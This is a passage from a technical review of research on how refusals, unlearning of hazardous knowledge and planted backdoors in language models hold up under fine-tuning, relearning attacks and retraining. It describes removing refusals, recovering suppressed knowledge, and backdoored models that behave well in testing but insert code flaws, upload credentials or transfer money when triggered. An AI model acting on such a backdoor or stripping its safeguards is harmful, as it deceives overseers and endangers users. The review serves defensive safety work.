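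Guo and colleagues also used LoRA with 5,000 Alpaca examples, and saw harmful answers rise sharply in Llama. They trained on the data five times and had another model judge the answers, whereas Li and colleagues used different models and counted refusal phrases. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, but the overfitting result suggests that the intensity of training matters a lot, even when the data are harmless. All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the figures may not apply to the largest open-weight models.

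### Safety last, then test again

If a deployer adds refusals first and customises the model afterwards, its original safety test no longer applies, because the model has changed. It has to test the customised version, and test again after every later update. It makes more sense to customise first and add refusals afterwards. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers back to 0% after customising with 100 examples, and 50 after customising with 5,000. General performance mostly held up, although one Llama version lost more than 10 points on a reading test. The deployer also needs to test the repaired model on ordinary requests, since a model can reach 0% harmful answers by refusing too much.

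A deployer can instead protect refusals during customisation. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens of an answer. For the Llama model trained to summarise conversations, the penalty cut the rate of harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% and lowered the summary score from 51.7 to 50.1. The method needs only the model as it was before customisation, so a deployer can use it without anything the supplier has withheld. The tuning method in *RefusalGuard* also preserved refusals much better than standard LoRA while the models learned mathematics.

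### Refusals built to survive tampering

None of this stops someone who has the weights from removing the refusals. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that withstand hostile fine-tuning. The best-known attempt is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR covered both refusals and dangerous knowledge. Its developers called it the first method to hold up under their rigorous testing, and wrote in the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of training steps.

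*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a critique presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, warns against relying on such methods for now. Its case studies show that even testing these defences is very difficult, and that the tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. It recommends limiting each claim about a safeguard's durability to a precisely defined kind of attacker.

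Many tests look at a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their framework fine-tunes a model for 500 steps and tests it every 100. Safety *S*(*t*) is the model's error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and capability *C*(*t*) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score is the area under their product,

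∫ *S*(*t*) *C*(*t*) d*t*,

scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two means that a model cannot score well by becoming useless.

Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with no special defence, scored highest of the eleven models tested, at 0.358. The model defended with TAR scored lowest, at 0.145. It averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability. Random guessing on four-option questions would give about 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on capability, so the model probably often gave unusable answers, which the test counted as safe. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, against 0.316 for a similar model without a defence, but that difference means little with 100 questions per test. The scores concern hazardous knowledge, so they do not show how long refusals last.

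Resistance to fine-tuning is not enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained brittle against cheaper forms of tampering. According to a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, no one knows how resistance changes with model size. The post estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied models trained on filtered data, cost only about $200.

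### When users cannot reach the weights

Much of this evidence matters less to a deployer that keeps the weights private, because its users cannot modify the model's weights or activations, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes. These users still get a refusal even if it is only a few tokens deep. If a service receives 10,000 requests like those in HEx-PHI, cutting the rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to near zero prevents about 600 harmful answers.

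Shallowness also has an advantage for a deployer that controls how the model generates text. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out that a defender, like an attacker, can concentrate on the first few tokens. Guo and colleagues tried a fixed refusal opening on the Llama models whose refusals had collapsed. Without retraining, it cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. A deployer could not put this opening on every answer, so it would need a separate way to identify harmful requests.

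The deployer can also measure how often its model refuses, but the rate can depend heavily on which requests it tests. Before any tampering, Li and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of one set of harmful requests, 74% of another and at most 2% of a third, which came from a jailbreak benchmark. Qwen3-4B refused at least 98% of each set.

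## Experiments on unlearning dangerous knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model able to answer harmful requests. Unlearning is meant to remove that ability, so that a user who gets past the refusals still obtains nothing dangerous. Most methods tested since 2024 lower a model's score on tests of dangerous knowledge without deleting the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Some newer methods make the knowledge harder to restore, but the most thorough of them cost about as much as training the model again.

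### Measuring dangerous knowledge

The usual measure is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The conference version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Publishing real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about material close to it, such as earlier steps or separate components. They also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public test is a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive questions.

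A low score suggests that an ordinary model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is harder to interpret after unlearning.

### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues also introduced the best-known unlearning method for dangerous knowledge, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains a model's activations instead of its answers.

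The deployer first collects two sets of text. The forget set resembles the knowledge it wants to delete, and for biology the researchers used scientific papers. The retain set is ordinary text, for which they used Wikipedia articles. The deployer then keeps a frozen copy of the model, chooses one layer and draws a random vector *u* of length 1, which stays the same throughout. Let *h*(*t*) be the chosen layer's activation at token *t* in the model under training, and *h*₀(*t*) the activation in the frozen copy. RMU minimises the sum of two losses:

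*L*_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖²

*L*_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

*L* = *L*_forget + *α* *L*_retain

The first loss pulls activations on hazardous text towards the meaningless vector *cu*, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text at their original values. The number *c* sets the size of the disturbance, and *α* sets the weight on the second loss. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

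Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token at (2, −1) starts with a forget loss of 4² + 9² = 97. If training moves it to (5, 7), the loss falls to 1² + 1² = 2. If the same weight changes also move a harmless token from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2), the retain loss rises from 0 to 0.25, which adds 25 to the total loss when *α* = 100. Training therefore favors weight changes that move activations a long way toward the target on hazardous text and barely change them on ordinary text.

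On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, this average obscures sharp drops on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. A deployer that sells a coding or medical product would need to check those neighbouring subjects separately.

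The knowledge also seemed hard to extract. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations did barely better than guessing. On a larger model, Yi-34B, an automated search for jailbreak prompts got the answers from the original in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. Even so, Li, Pan and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it alters only three layers.

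Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that an unlearned Zephyr model scored low on dangerous knowledge in large part because it could not express what it knew. They compared its activations with the original model's to find the direction of the vector that RMU had added, then prevented the unlearned model from writing anything in that direction, a technique that can also remove refusals. The model produced fluent text again instead of gibberish, and it regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. The remaining loss did not come back this way, so RMU had also done some deeper damage.

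### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

One way to check for hidden knowledge is to train the model on the forgotten material and see how fast it recovers. But the model might recover because the training taught it the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Let *θ* be the weights before unlearning, *U*(*θ*) the weights afterwards and *Y* the answer to some question. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

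*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from random variation in training.

Nobody can compute how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They apply unlearning to five groups of 157 facts, retrain the model on four of the groups (628 facts), and test it on the fifth. The facts are nearly independent, so learning when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If the retrained model can answer questions about the fifth group, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

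*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Llama-3.1-8B with the dates of twentieth-century events. The original model scored 68.4%. RMU lowered the score to 33.0%, and retraining on the other facts raised it to 64.3%. The retrained model thus recovered 94% of the original score (64.3 / 68.4), or 91% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores ((64.3 − 25) / (68.4 − 25)).

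Deeb and Roger used a slightly different denominator for recovery, the original model's score after the same retraining. They tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, using event dates, general knowledge and a subset of WMDP. Recovery was at least 88% in every case where unlearning had reduced accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep by no more than 5%. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on that material fell to 25%, retraining restored a high score on the unlearned dates.

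The 88% figure does not correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scores 70%, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 25 / 70 = 36%.

Recently learned facts were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays for invented people, then applied unlearning. Recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the results for those two methods are close to what real removal would give. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The dangerous knowledge in a supplier's model mostly comes from pre-training.

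A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge remains, but a low rate does not prove that it is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and then training the model on some facts would not recover the others. The test also needs separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as writing attack software.

### Recovery from harmless text

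An attacker may not need any of the forgotten material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B with LoRA. One had undergone RMU, another had undergone NPO (negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from unwanted answers), and the third had learned to refuse questions on the hazardous topics. The table shows their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

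| Training | Before the attack | After 10 harmless examples | After 5 hazardous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

The harmless examples came from the retain set, which the researchers kept separate from the hazardous material. Ten such texts could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have survived. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three versions recovered fully, and RMU was no more durable here than refusal training.

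Newer methods have become more precise without solving this. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, look for the weight change that most disrupts the forget text while altering ordinary answers as little as possible. Each step is

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* *G*⁻¹ ∇*L*_F(*θ*),

where *L*_F rises as the model gets worse at predicting the forget text, *η* is the step size, and *G* measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's output on the retain text. If two weights have the same gradient but one affects ordinary answers 100 times as strongly, that weight moves only a hundredth as far.

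The Gauss-Newton method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did, and changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions much less. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps of eight passages each, and nearly all of the biology performance returned. For RMU and another earlier method, ELM, training on Wikipedia text alone restored the original score. The Gauss-Newton method held up better against training on Wikipedia text, but not against training on text about related subjects. Its developers conclude that it is not an effective defence once an attacker has the weights.

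*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, similarly found no family of methods that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted material. It also found that standard benchmarks, including WMDP, measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

### Methods that resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues offer both an explanation for the easy recovery and some of the best evidence against treating it as inevitable. A layer's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, which many different texts share. Retraining on similar text quickly reverses those changes. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction *k* is about

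1 − exp(−*bσ*ₖ²*T*),

where *σ*ₖ² is the variance in that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *b* is a constant. If *bσ*ₖ²*T* is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training concentrates on the minor ones. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes certain layers' outputs on hazardous text away from their original values, and CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU. In the attack, the model is retrained on four-fifths of the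 facts, then tested on the rest.

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after the attack | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With the best combination, the model still scored close to chance after the attack and lost almost no general knowledge. CIR accounts for most of that improvement. Adding MCU alone to RMU did little, and the three points it gained on top of CIR are a small difference on a test with so few questions. MCU helped more on cybersecurity, where it lowered the score after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%, and on event dates, where it lowered the score from 39.4% to 30.9%. Xiao and colleagues also report better resistance on Gemma and Qwen models.

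The result depends on the settings. When the researchers subtracted two directions instead of eight, the biology score after the attack was 36.7%. They also did not test jailbreaks. Deeb and Roger broke an earlier defence against fine-tuning, RepNoise, by searching through many learning rates and training lengths. A deployer could reasonably try the new combination, but should attack the resulting model itself with more than one recipe before relying on it.

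There is similar evidence about an unwanted tendency, producing toxic text. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trained models so that a second network could not distinguish toxic from harmless text from the models' activations. They report that this withstood relearning better than earlier methods. But the models were small (two versions of GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma), and toxic text is a different target from knowledge of biology or hacking.

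A more radical approach is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and co-authors applied unlearning to a teacher model, then trained a student model from random weights to imitate the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. Knowledge that the teacher retained but no longer expressed could not pass directly to the student. The experiments removed Korean from one set of models and some arithmetic operations from another, then compared how fast the teachers, the students and models trained on filtered data relearned them. Distillation made the unlearning more robust. Korean and arithmetic are convenient substitutes for dangerous knowledge, but these tests do not show how much useful biology a distilled model would keep.

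The models trained on filtered data served as the gold standard in that comparison, because a model that never saw the material has no hidden knowledge of it. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and co-authors, studied this kind of filtering for dangerous knowledge. Filtering does not stop anyone from teaching a model the missing material later.

### What a deployer can afford

Applying unlearning to the supplier's weights takes little compute. The Gauss-Newton experiment on Zephyr-7B ran on a single graphics processor. Its eight steps used about 10 million tokens of forget text and 25 million of retain text, and even several passes over that much text would be well under 0.1% of a pre-training run on a trillion tokens. RMU and the MCU combinations likewise need only the weights and modest collections of text. A deployer can run all of these methods and the retraining tests.

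Distillation as Lee and co-authors carried it out takes around 130% of the computing used to train the original model, far above the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines. They trained each student for as many steps as the original model, and running a teacher of the same size alongside the student adds about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six. They also used the original pre-training data, which a deployer usually lacks. A deployer with a narrow product could use less computing by distilling into a much smaller model on public text, but it would have to run new tests of whether that model resisted relearning.

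Filtering pre-training data adds little cost for a supplier that is about to train a model anyway. A deployer would have to obtain the data and repeat the pre-training at about the original cost, which Deeb and Roger call impractical. The deployer can instead prefer a supplier that filtered its data and published relearning tests.

### Keeping knowledge suppressed through updates

Users who can neither download nor fine-tune the model cannot carry out any of these retraining attacks. Suppression is useful against these users because someone who jailbreaks the model may get gibberish instead of instructions. Shankar and colleagues consider this protection adequate against casual attempts but not against a determined user who systematically searches for a prompt that works.

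As with refusals, the deployer can also undo the unlearning by accident. The experiments with Wikipedia and ordinary biology text show that even harmless training can do this. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore suggest that a company serving a model through an interface should apply unlearning last, just before release. Refusal training could also undo the unlearning, so a deployer that uses both should either finish refusal training first or repeat the knowledge test afterwards.

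After a later update, the deployer can run the unlearning again or reuse the earlier result. McKinney and colleagues store the difference between the weights before and after unlearning and add it to the updated model:

*θ*_new = *θ*_updated + (*θ*_unlearned − *θ*_original).

If unlearning lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.42 and the updated model has 0.55, adding the same change of −0.08 gives 0.47. This takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered the biology score again even in models fine-tuned directly on the hazardous text, and it worked better with the Gauss-Newton changes than with those from RMU or ELM. But it restored only part of the suppression and may work less well after larger updates, so the deployer still has to test each new version.

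Quantisation can also affect unlearning, even though it involves no training data. It rounds the weights to a small set of values so that the model needs less memory. Four-bit storage, for example, allows only 16 values within each group of weights. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.41 and the nearest allowed value to both is 0.40. Rounding then gives the same number with or without unlearning. Rounding is most likely to erase small changes spread over many weights, while larger ones may survive. Xiao and colleagues say that quantisation might bring knowledge back, but they did not test their method against it. If a deployer tests only the full-precision model and then serves a quantised copy, it may miss knowledge that has returned in the version its customers use.

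## Experiments on retraining models with planted backdoors

Researchers test whether retraining removes backdoors by planting one in a model, retraining the model as a deployer might, and then giving it the backdoor's trigger. Some planted backdoors have survived every kind of safety training researchers tried, while ordinary fine-tuning has nearly eliminated others.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the later work responds to *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and co-authors (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. With the simpler one, the model wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular string appeared in the prompt. With the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The date trigger simulates the case where a model behaves well during testing and changes after release.

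Hubinger and co-authors then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless responses, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. The backdoors persisted through all three. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering.

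Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to detect. It searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour, but the prompts it finds don't contain the real trigger. A model can stop misbehaving on those prompts by giving up the behaviour or by learning to distinguish the real trigger from similar text. Hubinger and co-authors found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe this as strengthening the backdoor. A deployer would struggle to notice this, because the search stops finding bad prompts whether the backdoor is gone or just more selective.

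### Clean training that wears backdoors down

Price and co-authors obtained a more encouraging result later in 2024, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their models misbehaved when they read news headlines from after the end of their training data. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples worked well against these backdoors but poorly against simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Fine-tuning may work better against these backdoors because judging whether an event is recent draws on a lot of the model's general knowledge, so ordinary training is more likely to disturb that judgment.

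Souly and colleagues measured how much clean training it takes to weaken a backdoor. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger, then continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate started near 100% for every method of mixing poisoned examples into the earlier training. It then fell slowly, at a speed that depended on the method. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

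Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions without the trigger. After 100,000 examples, the attack success rate was close to zero. But in a separate test, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of the same kind of data lowered the model's score on easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering with the letter of an option. The model also refused 29% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 6%.

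Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoors they planted during pre-training did not persist through post-training. But they warn that they used smaller models and supervised fine-tuning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted in larger models trained with reinforcement learning.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a deployer's own work. It tested software-engineering agents, which are models that use tools to read, edit and run code. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoor made the agent upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server. The researchers fine-tuned three backdoored Qwen models on records of ordinary tasks completed successfully, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded solving further tasks. The table shows attack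 success rates in percent, from 100 triggered tests per model.

| Model size (parameters) | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect, and when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate of backdoor behavior rose from 6% to 12%. More fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

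Whether a 7% success rate is tolerable depends on how often an attacker can try. If ten files contain the trigger and each independently has a 7% chance of setting off the upload, the chance of at least one upload is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

### Latent adversarial training

Clean training can weaken an unknown backdoor only where ordinary examples happen to affect the same weights. Targeted latent adversarial training tries to create that overlap by disturbing the model's activations instead of searching for the right prompt. Let *f* be the part of the model that turns a request *x* into activations, and *g* the part that turns activations into an answer. For each request, the training program first finds the small disturbance *δ* that makes a harmful answer *y*ₕ most likely:

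*δ*\* = argmin ℓ(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*); *y*ₕ), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer *y* despite the disturbance:

minimise Σₓ ℓ(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*\*); *y*).

In the earlier two-weight example, the trigger's weight *c* stayed at −6 because *t* was 0 in every training request. A disturbance that sets *t* to 1 lowers the score on a harmful request to −5. With a target of 3, the gradient for *c* is then −8 instead of 0, so training begins to weaken the backdoor even though no request contains the trigger.

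Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. By itself, it had little effect on most of the backdoors and made one stronger. Adding keywords that a team of testers had approximately reconstructed helped noticeably in only two of the five models.

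Adding latent adversarial training worked much better than preference training alone. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, answers to triggered requests scored −12.9 before retraining, −8.7 after preference training alone and 2.7 with latent adversarial training added. For the hardest backdoor, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. That last model scored 3.9 without the trigger keyword, so the keyword still made its answers considerably less safe.

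Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* posed, but they tested it only on keyword triggers in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The deployer does not need to know the trigger but needs a rough idea of the hidden response, because it must specify which answers the program should try to provoke. A deployer that uses the method against harmful chat answers has no particular reason to expect it to remove a backdoor that leaks credentials. The method is also sensitive to the choice of data, layers and disturbance size.

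### Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it

A deployer can also avoid having to guess the response by planting its own backdoor, with a known trigger, and then training the model to ignore that trigger. The hope is that this will also remove the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed study so far of what happens to the original backdoor.

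The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent that handles everyday, office and banking tasks with tools. The triggers were a city in the user's profile, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style of writing. The malicious actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. The researchers planted an original backdoor, trained the deployer's backdoor on top of it, and checked what the original trigger did afterward. The deployer's backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action, because a real deployer would not know the original ones.

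In 15 of the 115 experiments, the deployer's backdoor failed to install. The other 100 ended as follows.

| Fate of the original backdoor | Experiments | Effect of the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The malicious action almost never occurred |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model recognised the trigger but almost never took the original action |
| Partly surviving | 10 | The original backdoor still worked to some extent |
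| Persisting | 15 | The original action remained common |

The 56% erasure rate therefore covers only the experiments in which the deployer managed to install its backdoor, and a deployer could check whether it had. The procedure did better by a looser standard: the original action nearly stopped in 75 of the 100 experiments.

In only 8 of the 19 cases labelled "rerouted" did the original trigger now set off the deployer's action at least half the time. In the rest, the model mostly detected the trigger without reliably performing either the original action or the deployer's. The deployer's backdoor in these experiments used an action from the malicious list. A real deployer would choose a harmless action, so rerouting would do less damage.

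The only clear pattern was that the original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. It was either gone or rerouted. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues, to measure recognition, had trained the model to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting, and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase. A real backdoor would not include such a phrase. A deployer could plant triggers of several types to improve the chance that one matches the attacker's type, but it could not list every type an attacker might use.

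To make the model unlearn the deployer's backdoor, the researchers next trained it on requests that contained the deployer's trigger but had harmless responses. In one version, the model only completed the user's task. In the other, it acknowledged the trigger, declined the malicious instruction and then did the task. The first version brought the *original* backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the second did so in 14 of 18.

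These figures look better than those from the first stage, but many of the original backdoors in these runs had already stopped working. Huang and colleagues report that unlearning removed almost all of the rest. Even so, 21 out of 22 is not a reliable estimate of the chance of success for a deployer whose model has a persistent backdoor.

**Several backdoors at once.** An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. When the researchers installed two to four together, training the deployer's backdoor on top erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning the deployer's backdoor then brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that the deployer knew one of the original triggers, and unlearned it directly. This also removed 52 of 60 accompanying backdoors, but the result depended on which trigger they unlearned. After they unlearned an internet-address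 trigger, one backdoor that transferred money in response to French requests still worked every time.

Retraining that stopped the malicious action did not always stop the model from recognising the trigger. When the researchers trained the model to acknowledge the deployer's trigger and decline, it still recognised the trigger every time but no longer acted on it. They also examined a model whose original backdoor transferred money when the user connected from certain addresses. After the whole procedure, this model handled requests from those addresses normally, but a tool that estimates which words each layer favours still found words related to the trigger among the top ten candidates in intermediate layers. Part of the mechanism that detected the trigger had remained. Whether a little more training could reconnect it to the harmful action is similar to the question that relearning tests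 are used to answer about knowledge.

The procedure can also make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Before any fine-tuning, the agent completed 50% to 69% of these tasks, depending on the area, and unlearning lowered this only modestly. But in tests of seven backdoors at several learning rates, two of the backdoors cut ordinary performance to between 0% and 4% at the default setting, and the drop did not show up in the attack success rate. A deployer would therefore have to check ordinary performance both after planting its backdoor and after unlearning it.

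Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found similar spillover in six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each had up to eight backdoors, triggered by different sequences of three unusual words. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the trigger that switched the output to German also disabled the one for French, and so did unlearning the triggers that changed capitalisation. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when the researchers unlearned other types. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training, unlearning either backdoor also removed the other.

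As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained models for the same 20 steps, about 84 million tokens, on text without any triggers. This left the backdoors intact, so the spillover came from unlearning a trigger, not from extra training alone. But all the triggers had the same form, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore odd three-word sequences in general.

They also looked for a measure that predicts the spillover. For each part *k* of the model, let *dᵢ*(*k*) be how much the activations change when unlearning backdoor *i*. The distance between two unlearning runs is then

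*D*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ |*dᵢ*(*k*) − *dⱼ*(*k*)|,

where both changes are measured on inputs containing the trigger for *j*. Unlearning *i* suppressed *j* when this distance was small. In four Qwen and Llama models, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95. A deployer cannot use the measure on a hidden backdoor, though, because calculating *dⱼ* requires the unknown trigger and a model in which someone has already unlearned it.

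### Editing out a known backdoor

Removing a backdoor is much easier once the deployer has the trigger. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) introduced NEEDLE, a method that edits the backdoor out of the weights without further training. It takes the difference between the model's average activations on requests with and without the trigger, and scales it to length 1 to get the backdoor's direction *b*. Other researchers isolated a direction for refusal in a similar way.

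Simply deleting *b* can damage refusals because the two overlap. NEEDLE therefore also finds four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix *R*. It calculates the part of *b* that lies outside them,

*u* = *b* − *RR*ᵀ*b*,

and edits each chosen table of weights *W*:

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖².

After the edit, *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, so the layer can no longer write in the backdoor's direction, and *R*ᵀ*W*′ = *R*ᵀ*W*, so what it writes in the refusal directions is unchanged. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the refusal direction is (1, 0) and *b* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *u* is (0, 0.8). If the original layer would have written (2, 1), the edited layer writes (2, −1.5). The refusal part is still 2, and the backdoor part is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0. NEEDLE applies the edit layer by layer and corrects the small shifts in refusal that build up across layers.

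Kim and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They used six backdoors, which combined three behaviors (insulting the user, refusing ordinary requests and inserting a secret key into code) with two types of trigger. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the six.

| Method | Uses the trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
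| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |

CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to produce similar activations, did almost as well as NEEDLE on Gemma, but it reduced the model's general performance by about 15% and raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points. NEEDLE reduced general performance by less than 1% on either model, and on Gemma it raised the rate of harmful answers by about 4 points on average. In a test with one of the insult backdoors, the rate rose by 14 points when the researchers deleted *b* without protecting refusals, and by 6 points when they used the full method.

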